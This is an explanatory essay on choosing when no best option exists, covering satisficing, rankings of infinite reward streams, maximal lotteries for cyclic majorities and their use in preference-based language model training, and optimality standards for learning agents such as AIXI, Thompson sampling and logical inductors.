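### Is good enough ever a reason?

A threshold turns the problem into one of *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's 1950s term for choosing an option because it is good enough. Simon had in mind people who lack the information or computing power to find the best option. Schmidtz treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking. A house-hunter who stops at the first satisfactory house may miss a better one but saves time for other things, so settling for less on one goal can make their life better overall.

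That defence doesn't cover someone who already knows about the better option. If two buyers offer $200,000 and $210,000 for your house at the same moment, and you would rather have more, you can't justify taking the lower offer by calling it satisfactory, because the higher one is satisfactory too. Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* uses a similar pair of offers to pose a dilemma for satisficers. If they say that being good enough always justifies a choice, they have to allow the lower offer. If they say it does so only in special circumstances, such as when waiting would cause anxiety, an ordinary maximiser can count the anxiety against waiting and reach the same decision.

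The owner of the ever-better wine knows all the options and loses nothing by waiting, so neither ignorance nor the burden of waiting can justify stopping. The philosopher Roy Sorensen concludes that every choice is then irrational. *Can God Satisfice?* (Kraay 2013) quotes his verdict that "reason declares there is no permissible alternative". He argues that it is irrational to choose an option when you know you could have had a better one without giving anything up, and whichever day the owner drinks the wine, a later day would have been better.

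Pollock disagrees and holds that the owner may drink the wine on any day when it is good enough. Michael Slote imagines a fountain of youth that gives more life and happiness the closer you stand to it, with no closest point at which you can stand. He thinks that standing at some distances is rational even though standing closer is better, so he separates what is rational from what is ideally rational. Kraay also reports an argument by Bruce Langtry that a correct theory should recommend picking something good in such cases, and so shouldn't also rule out every option. Sorensen could reply that this assumes a correct theory has to recommend something.

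Drinking the wine on New Year's Eve is hard to justify over drinking it the next day. Schmidtz defends picking a day by having the owner first choose between picking some day and never picking one, and picking is clearly better. This gives a good reason to drink the wine eventually, but it can't justify New Year's Eve in particular, because we could just as well group the options differently. If the choice is between picking a day this century, picking a later day and never picking, then picking a later day is best, and we could repeat that comparison with every century.

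Tucker argues in *How to Think About Satisficing* that people who pick a day aren't satisficing. A satisficer, in Tucker's sense, wants a certain amount for its own sake and no more. The owner of the wine wants it to be as good as possible, and accepts less only because there is no best day. Tucker calls this *motivated submaximisation*, which means taking less than you could because some other consideration counts against taking more. Most philosophers find it plausible that this can be appropriate, though Tucker thinks Sorensen's view has some merit too.

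Both sides can agree that day 100 is better than day 1 and that never drinking is worse than either, but they disagree about whether to call day 100 rational. Someone designing a program needs the ranking more than the label, because calling every program equally irrational gives no reason to avoid the one that never drinks. But the ranking also implies that every program for this problem can be surpassed. Kraay makes the same point about God, who is supposed to be unsurpassable. Even if a creator may settle for a good enough world when there is always a better one, another creator could have done more.

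### Rewards that go on for ever

A goal that runs forever raises a further difficulty, because total rewards may be infinite. Suppose a depot can follow plan X, which earns €2 on the first day and €1 on every later day, or plan Y, which earns €1 every day. X is plainly better, but both totals are infinite. Discounting later days makes the totals finite, but it values a euro tomorrow less than a euro today, which the firm may not want. Comparing long-run averages treats all days alike, but it can't distinguish the plans because both average €1 a day.

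The *overtaking criterion* compares running totals instead. X is better than Y if, from some day on, X's running total stays ahead of Y's by at least some fixed positive amount. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, writes the condition as

lim inf of (x₁ − y₁) + … + (xₙ − yₙ) > 0,

where the lim inf is the lowest level to which the sums keep returning as n grows. In the example, X leads by €1 every day, so it is better.

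The criterion leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose X now earns €1 on odd days and nothing on even days, while Y does the opposite. X's lead is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so X doesn't overtake Y because its lead keeps returning to 0. Y doesn't overtake X either, because it never leads. If we give Y an extra 50 cents on the first day, X's lead alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, and the criterion still ranks neither plan above the other. The extra 50 cents would have broken a tie, so the criterion must be failing to compare the plans rather than ranking them as equal.

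To fill all such gaps consistently, we would need a complete ranking of plans. Economists usually want this ranking to have the two properties in Basu and Mitra's theorem about generations, with days in place of generations. The first is the Pareto principle (earning more on some day and less on none is better), and the second is equal treatment of times (exchanging two days' rewards makes no difference). By repeating such exchanges, we can rearrange the rewards of any finite number of days without making a plan better or worse. But we can't treat every infinite rearrangement as making no difference, because one of them would turn a plan that earns €1 on every even day into a plan that earns €1 only on every fourth day, which is worse by the Pareto principle.

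Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking with both properties exists. His proof starts with the pairs of plans that the two principles rank by themselves, where one plan, after a finite rearrangement, earns at least as much as the other every day and more on some day. A general lemma then shows that some complete ranking agrees with all these comparisons. But the lemma depends on the axiom of choice, the assumption that we can pick one member from each set in any collection, even without a rule for picking.

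Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes a way to compare any two streams using a free ultrafilter, which here labels some sets of days "large". For every set of days, exactly one of the set and its complement is large. Finite sets are never large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large one. X is then at least as good as Y if X's running total is at least as high as Y's on a large set of days. In the example with the extra 50 cents, X is ahead on odd days and Y on even days, so the ranking depends on whether the set of odd days is large. The ultrafilter must specify which set is large for every possible way of dividing the days in two, and no explicit rule can do that.

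Lauwers proves that other constructions can't avoid the problem, because any complete ranking with both properties yields a mathematical object whose existence can't be proved without something like the axiom of choice. Zame similarly shows that the ranking can't be a measurable set. For any ranking that we can define explicitly, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove that it has both properties. Basu and Mitra's theorem also rules out representing the ranking with a utility function.

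Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* also contained a theorem that such rankings must leave almost all pairs tied. In a correction to the paper, Greinecker and Nielsen showed that this is false by describing rankings that order almost every pair strictly. The mistake doesn't affect the other theorems.

Therefore, no program can apply a ranking of this kind to all infinite plans. A program that reads two plans day by day and eventually gives an answer defines a measurable ranking, and so does one that keeps revising its answer until it settles on the right one.

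A program can succeed with a narrower set of plans. Suppose every plan eventually repeats, as it must if a program with finite memory runs in a city with finitely many states and no randomness. We can first compare the plans' long-run averages. If these are equal, X's lead over Y also eventually repeats, and we can prefer X if that lead is positive on average. This gives a complete ranking with both properties. In the original example, X's lead of 1, 0, 1, 0 averages 0.5, so X is better. The extra 50 cents for Y produces an exact tie.

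### When a majority goes round in a circle

An optimum can also be missing from a finite set, if the preferences form a cycle. This can happen to a group even when every member has a complete ranking. Suppose twelve drivers rank the three routes as follows:

| Drivers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |

The drivers prefer route A to B by 7 votes to 5, B to C by 8 to 4, and C to A by 9 to 3. Whichever route the firm picks, there is another route that most drivers prefer.

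*Optimization and Beyond* proposes that someone with cyclic preferences should treat all the options in the top cycle as equally good and pick any of them. The top cycle contains every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of wins. This rule always gives an answer, but it can be a bad one. Suppose three drivers also consider route D, which is route C with a pointless detour, and their rankings from best to worst are A, B, C, D for the first, B, C, D, A for the second, and C, D, A, B for the third. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and D beats A. All three drivers prefer C to D, but D is in the top cycle, so the firm could choose the detour.

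A better method uses the size of each majority and allows the firm to choose at random. Let m(x, y) be the margin by which x beats y, with a minus sign if x loses. A lottery p over the options is a *maximal lottery* if its average margin against every option is at least zero:

the sum of p(x) × m(x, y) over all x ≥ 0, for every y.

Germain Kreweras described this rule in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it in the 1980s. Computer scientists often call the lottery a von Neumann winner. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

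We can prove that a maximal lottery exists by treating the comparison as a game. Two players each name an option, and the second pays the first the margin by which the first player's option wins. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this game has a value v. The first player has a lottery that earns at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has one that limits the average loss to v. The players have the same options, and exchanging their roles only reverses the payments, so v must equal −v. Therefore v is 0, and the first player's lottery is maximal.

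For the twelve drivers, count each vote as 0.1, so that the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. The unit doesn't affect the result. If the lottery picks the routes with probabilities a, b and c, the three conditions are

- against A: 0.6c − 0.2b ≥ 0;
- against B: 0.2a − 0.4c ≥ 0;
- against C: 0.4b − 0.6a ≥ 0.

If we multiply these by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 and add them, the left-hand sides cancel. So none of the three can be above zero, which means they all equal zero. This gives b = 3c and a = 2c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6.

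B gets the highest probability because its only loss, to A, is narrow. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the three drivers with four routes, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each and never picks D, the pointless detour.

The firm does need to commit to the result of the draw, because the guarantee covers only the lottery as a whole. If the lottery picks A, nine of the twelve drivers would rather switch to C, and after that eight would rather switch to B.

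A maximal lottery may also fail to exist when there are infinitely many options. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever lottery the first player uses, the second can name a number high enough to win at least 99% of the time. This game therefore has no maximal lottery, for much the same reason that there is no best day to drink the ever-better wine.

### Training language models on majorities

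Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses they prefer, then fit a reward that predicts the answers. A single reward can't reproduce a cycle. If each of the twelve drivers compared every pair of responses from A, B and C, then B and C would each win 13 of their 24 comparisons. The usual method, applied to all these verdicts, would give B and C the same reward, although B beats C by 8 votes to 4.

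In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback*. They train one model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so this amounts to looking for a maximal lottery, except that they also penalise the policy for moving too far from the starting model. They tested the method on summarising text.

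In 2025, Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues explicitly connected the method to maximal lotteries and argued that it follows majorities more faithfully than training on a reward does. The same year, Kaizhao Liu and colleagues showed that if people's rankings are random in a certain sense, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are much less random, so this doesn't tell us how common cycles are in practice.

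The lottery can be hard to find because two learners that each follow their own gradient may circle the solution without reaching it. This happens in the example where one program raises x × y and the other lowers it. The average of all the policies so far can then be close to the solution even when the latest policy isn't, but an average of many large models is awkward to use. Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues developed a method whose latest policy approaches the solution of the penalised problem.

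### Is each standard a new objective?

We could describe someone who accepts a good enough option as maximising a score that is 1 for every acceptable option and 0 for every other. *Optimization and Beyond* interprets satisficing this way, as choosing an option that is at least as good as its rivals at being "good enough". The same method works if we count an option as acceptable when it falls within any given margin below the supremum. The new objective has at least one optimum, and usually many. Describing the choice as maximising is informative if we fix the threshold before looking at what was chosen.

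But this objective doesn't match Eve's preferences, because it ranks one piece and a million pieces equally if both pass, and she prefers the million. If we add her preference for more apple as a tie-break, there is again no optimum. Binding herself to a plan doesn't give her an optimum either, because for every plan she could bind herself to, there is a better one.

If a lottery's score is its average margin against whichever option does best against it, the maximal lottery maximises this score. For the twelve drivers, always picking A scores −0.6, B −0.2 and C −0.4, while the maximal lottery scores 0, the highest possible. The score is continuous, and the lotteries over finitely many options form a compact set, so the extreme value theorem gives another proof that an optimum exists.

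No expected utility function could replace this score, because a mixture's expected utility can never exceed that of its best part. The score also depends on which options are available. If route C closes, the lottery always picks A, because A beats B. B's probability then falls from 1/2 to 0, even though no driver has changed their mind about A and B.

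## How can a learner succeed if no learner is best everywhere?

In most of the examples so far, the firm knew what each option would lead to, or at least how likely each result was. A firm that sends its delivery program to an unfamiliar city knows neither, so the program has to learn and may have to act before it has learned anything.

Suppose the program starts work in one of two towns. In each, a large customer forms a permanent opinion of the firm from the route of its first delivery. The table shows the daily reward from then on.

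| First route | Ashford | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| B | 0 for ever | 1 for ever |

The program can't tell which town it is in until it has sent the first van, and after that its actions make no difference. Starting with A is best in Ashford and worst in Barton. Tossing a coin gives an average of 1/2 in both towns, which is not the best in either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses an environment like this, in which the first action leads to "heaven" or "hell". A situation with low rewards and no way out is called a *trap*.

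### Every policy is unbeaten

Instead of an optimum, we could require only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy that meets this condition is *Pareto optimal*, which makes it a maximal option when we compare policies across all environments at once. An earlier paper, *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, treated Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for any agent that aims to be optimal.

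Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if we consider all computable environments. Suppose another policy did at least as well as ours in every environment and better in some. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. We can build an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the next action is the one our policy takes, and 0 for ever otherwise. Our policy does better in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that the other policy does at least as well in all of them.

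The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy isn't. So a program that always takes the most expensive road is Pareto optimal, as is one that never sends a van.

### Weighting the environments

If we give each environment a weight, we can rank policies by their weighted average reward. These weights are a *prior*, the probabilities the learner starts with. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises expected discounted reward under a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment, usually more to those with short programs. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same average as a measure of intelligence.

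This gives a ranking with an optimum, but the ranking depends heavily on the prior. Leike and Hutter show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, is almost optimal under some prior. That prior gives some weight to every environment, but it puts most of the weight on one that behaves normally while the learner follows the policy, then gives zero reward forever after any deviation.

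Suppose this threatening environment has 100 times the weight of all the learner's ordinary beliefs together, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The ordinary beliefs then have a probability of only 1/101, so the learner expects at most about 0.0099 from deviating. If it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, it won't deviate. It also won't discover its mistake, because both sets of beliefs predict the same observations while it obeys. With such a prior, AIXI could keep predicting only every third symbol of a sequence correctly, although random guesses between two symbols would be right half the time.

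Leike and Hutter call such priors unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. Requiring the prior's programming language to translate easily into a standard language still leaves open which standard to choose.

### Counting the shortfall

We can compare the learner with the policy that would have done best in its actual environment, instead of averaging over environments. *Regret* is how much less reward a learner earned than a stated comparison strategy would have. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) use the policy with the highest expected total reward over the same number of steps as the comparison.

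Suppose road B always gives a reward of 1 and road A always gives 0. One learner takes A on dispatches 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, in case A has improved. Another takes A on every tenth dispatch.

| Dispatches | Regret, checking at powers of two | Regret, checking every tenth time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 100,000 |

Regret for checking at powers of two grows logarithmically, so the average loss per dispatch shrinks towards 0. Regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps is called *sublinear*. Checking every tenth time gives linear regret, because the average loss stays at 0.1 per dispatch.

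Traps make sublinear regret impossible to guarantee. If the program chooses A first with probability q, its expected regret after m days is (1 − q) × m in Ashford and q × m in Barton. These add up to m, so the expected regret is at least m/2 in one of the towns, whatever q is.

Leike and colleagues therefore assume *recoverability*. If someone follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one, the gap between their prospects and those of someone who followed the best policy all along must shrink to zero as the switch comes later. Without this assumption, even a policy that is optimal for discounted rewards can have linear regret. For example, suppose the firm has to choose once between two plans. The first earns 1 today and 0.1 on every later day, and the second earns nothing today and 0.9 on every later day. With a daily discount factor of 0.5, the first plan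 is worth 1.1 and the second 0.9, but the first plan's undiscounted total falls 0.8 further behind with each later day.

### Acting optimally in the end

We could also ignore early mistakes and require the learner to act well eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two such standards. Both use the learner's shortfall at each step, which is the highest discounted reward any policy could expect from the learner's current position minus the discounted reward the learner can expect, with both rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires this shortfall to approach 0 in every environment, while *weak asymptotic optimality* requires only its average over all steps so far to do so.

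The learner that checks road A at powers of two is weakly but not strongly optimal in that city. With a discount of 0.9, it loses at least 0.1 of the possible value each time it checks. It never stops checking, so these losses keep recurring, but the checks become rarer, so its average shortfall goes to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided the discounting is computable. For example, suppose the discount is 0.9 and a city has two roads, where each trip by A gives a reward of 0.5 and each trip by B gives nothing. Taking B three times in a row reduces the value of the learner's prospects from 0.5 to at most about 0.36, so a strongly optimal learner must stop doing this after some day T. A second city is identical, except that after day T, the third trip in a row by B gives a reward of 1, and so does every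 later trip by B. The learner sees the same rewards in both cities, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the difference. It gets at most 0.5 a day, although always taking B would be worth 0.81.

A deterministic learner that we can run fails even the weak standard, because an environment can contain a copy of the learner's program and reward only the action that the program doesn't choose.

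Neither argument applies to a randomised learner, because it need not have a fixed day after which its experiments stop, and an environment can't predict its coin tosses. But the experiments have to be long enough. If a learner takes B with probability 1/t on day t, independently each day, it will almost surely take B infinitely often, but three times in a row only finitely often.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve this with an agent called Inq. It considers "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow one if it expects to learn more from it. Since its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, its chance of exploring tends to 0. They prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it doesn't look further and further ahead over time. No program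 can run Inq exactly for this whole class, because its prior depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment, which is uncomputable. For smaller classes, its exploration method can be practical.

*Thompson sampling* is simpler. The learner picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the real one until most of its discounted future has passed, then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that the learner's expected shortfall approaches 0, and that its regret is sublinear if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is well behaved.

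| Standard | What must approach 0 | Who can meet it in all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall, with probability 1 | Inq, with a bounded horizon, but no deterministic policy |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | The average shortfall so far, with probability 1 | Inq, with a bounded horizon, but no computable deterministic policy |

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, it keeps testing for a shortcut that may have opened since the last test, and it loses the same amount of reward with every test. They leave open whether it is weakly optimal, though later work describes it as weakly optimal.

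### The trouble with trying everything

Asymptotic optimality compares the learner only with policies that start from its present position. In Ashford, a program that starts with B can never earn anything again, but no other policy could from that position either, so its shortfall is 0. From the second day on, every policy is strongly optimal in both towns, even though every policy has linear regret in at least one.

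The standard can also push a learner into traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that no sequence of actions brings almost maximal rewards forever. An asymptotically optimal agent then has to keep trying everything, because any sequence of actions might lead to something better. They prove that every event eventually happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself.

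Suppose a program runs a fleet of vans, and a frozen lake might be a shortcut, but each crossing has at least a 1% chance of sinking the whole fleet. If the program tries the crossing 1,000 times, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of keeping its vans.

Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest standard of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. In a small simulated environment with dangers, it did better than both its weak mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee doesn't protect Mentee from the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor drives across the lake, Mentee may lose the fleet while learning from it.

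### Problems with no fastest program

A firm may also want its program to solve problems as quickly as possible. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, so every choice has a better one, as with the ever-better wine. Weisstein, in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, gives a version for a yes-or-no problem. If any program solves it in T steps, another solves it in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of T. If one program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some long input, another may take only about 1,000, up to a fixed factor, and a third is faster still. The number of steps never reaches 0, because each faster program may be faster only on longer inputs.

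However, Leonid Levin found a program that is close to the fastest for any problem whose answers we can check quickly. One such problem is finding a route under 100 km that visits 40 addresses, because we can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. Levin's *universal search* runs all possible programs side by side, checks their outputs, and stops at the first correct answer.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple schedule. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets half of the remaining steps, program 3 gets half of what is left after that, and so on:

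1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, …

Program 3 runs on every eighth step. If it needs 100 steps to find and check an answer, the search finishes by step 796. In Levin's version, a program that is ℓ bits long gets 2^−ℓ of the steps, so the search takes at most 2^ℓ times as long as that program takes to find and check an answer. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but for a 50-bit program it is about 10¹⁵. If no correct answer exists, the search never stops.

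*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies this bound to AI agents that face unfamiliar tasks. The factor depends on the length of the best solver's description, so a learner could reduce it by finding a language in which useful solvers have short descriptions. Shortening a description from 50 bits to 20 would reduce the factor from about 10¹⁵ to about a million.

Blum's theorem is consistent with Levin's result because Levin's bound includes the time needed to check the answer. The only way to check a bare "yes" to one of Blum's problems may be to solve the problem again. If checking is quick, no program can be faster than universal search by more than a fixed factor, apart from the time spent checking.

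Hutter extends the idea to problems whose answers can't be checked quickly by searching for proofs as well. His program spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that other programs solve the problem within some time limit, 10% calculating those limits, and 80% running the program with the shortest limit found so far. If the time limit is easy to calculate, his program takes at most about five times as long as any program with such a proof, plus a fixed delay. By Blum's theorem, much faster programs may still exist, but we can't prove that they solve the problem correctly. The fixed delay makes the method impractical, because Hutter estimates that it would be more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for a proof of 1,000 bits.

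### Beliefs that nobody can exploit

Universal search only has to stay within a fixed factor of each rival's speed, so it doesn't have to be the fastest program for any problem. We can judge a learner's beliefs similarly, by how much each of many rivals could win by betting against them.

Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so a perfect reasoner is certain of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, but a program with limited time has to guess. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues treat the program's probability for each claim as the price of a ticket that pays €1 if the claim is true. Traders, which are programs that run reasonably quickly, can buy and sell tickets at these prices every day. A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A *logical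 inductor* is a learner whose prices no trader can exploit.

For example, suppose that every day the program prices a new claim of a certain kind, and a proof of the claim always appears the next day. If the price is always 90 cents, a trader can buy one ticket a day and gain 10 cents each time, with little money at risk. A logical inductor's prices for these claims must therefore approach €1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that if prices never reflect a pattern that a quick program can find, a trader could exploit that pattern.

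Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Each day, the program searches for prices at which a large group of traders with limited budgets could gain almost nothing in total. A fixed-point theorem shows that these prices exist.

The guarantee puts no limit on how long the program takes to learn a pattern. *Logical Induction* shows that if we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor, so it could price tickets absurdly for a million days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and no upper limits on what a reasoner with limited computation can do.

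### From beliefs to choices

Good prices alone may not lead to good choices. If the program wrongly thinks road B is bad and never takes it, no ticket on B's reward is ever settled, so nobody can profit from the mistake. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with this by judging the learner only on rewards it actually receives.

In each round, their learner picks one of a finite number of options and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Its rivals are *hypotheses*, which each recommend an option and promise a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

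- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the total by which its rewards fall short of its promises must grow without limit.

Suppose road A always gives a reward of 0.6, while road B gives 1 or 0 depending on a different remote digit of π each day. The hypothesis "take A and expect 0.6" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent can estimate less than 0.6 only finitely often. To avoid overestimating, it must then get at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits better than a coin toss, B gives only 0.5 on average, so it has to take A almost all the time.

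Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. The hypothesis that promises the most reward wins, pays that amount out of its savings, and receives the actual reward. One that promises too much runs out of money and can't win again until it has saved more. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so all of them get more chances. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards 0 and is below 0.02 by round 100, so the agent's average overestimate also shrinks towards 0.

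This standard can disagree with regret when the environment predicts the learner. Suppose road A always pays 0.5, and road B pays 1 if a competitor with a copy of the program predicts that it will take A, and 0 otherwise. Here is what three deterministic programs earn per round, and what they would have earned by always taking the better road while the competitor's predictions stayed the same:

| Program | Earns | Better fixed road | Regret |
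|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Alternates | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always takes B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Alternating has the lowest regret but gets only half as much reward as always taking A. The program also cannot get the 1.00 in the top row, because B stops giving a reward as soon as the program takes it. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A almost always, because the hypothesis "take A and expect 0.5" is correct every time.

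More generally, if the agent can quickly identify an option that guarantees some reward in each round, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. This rules out schemes that keep draining its money. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and like a logical inductor, it may do badly for a finite period of any length. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, by contrast, requires the best program for a given machine, which is usually much harder to build.

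The criterion also allows many outcomes when two such agents play against each other. Suppose each can cooperate or defect. They get 0.75 each if both cooperate and 0.25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the pair can settle arbitrarily close to any mixture of outcomes that gives both more than 0.25. They may therefore learn to cooperate or to take turns being the lone defector, whereas learners that minimise regret end up defecting.

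The criterion covers only the reward in the current round, so it doesn't help with traps either. A program that starts with B in Ashford can still satisfy it by learning to expect no reward.
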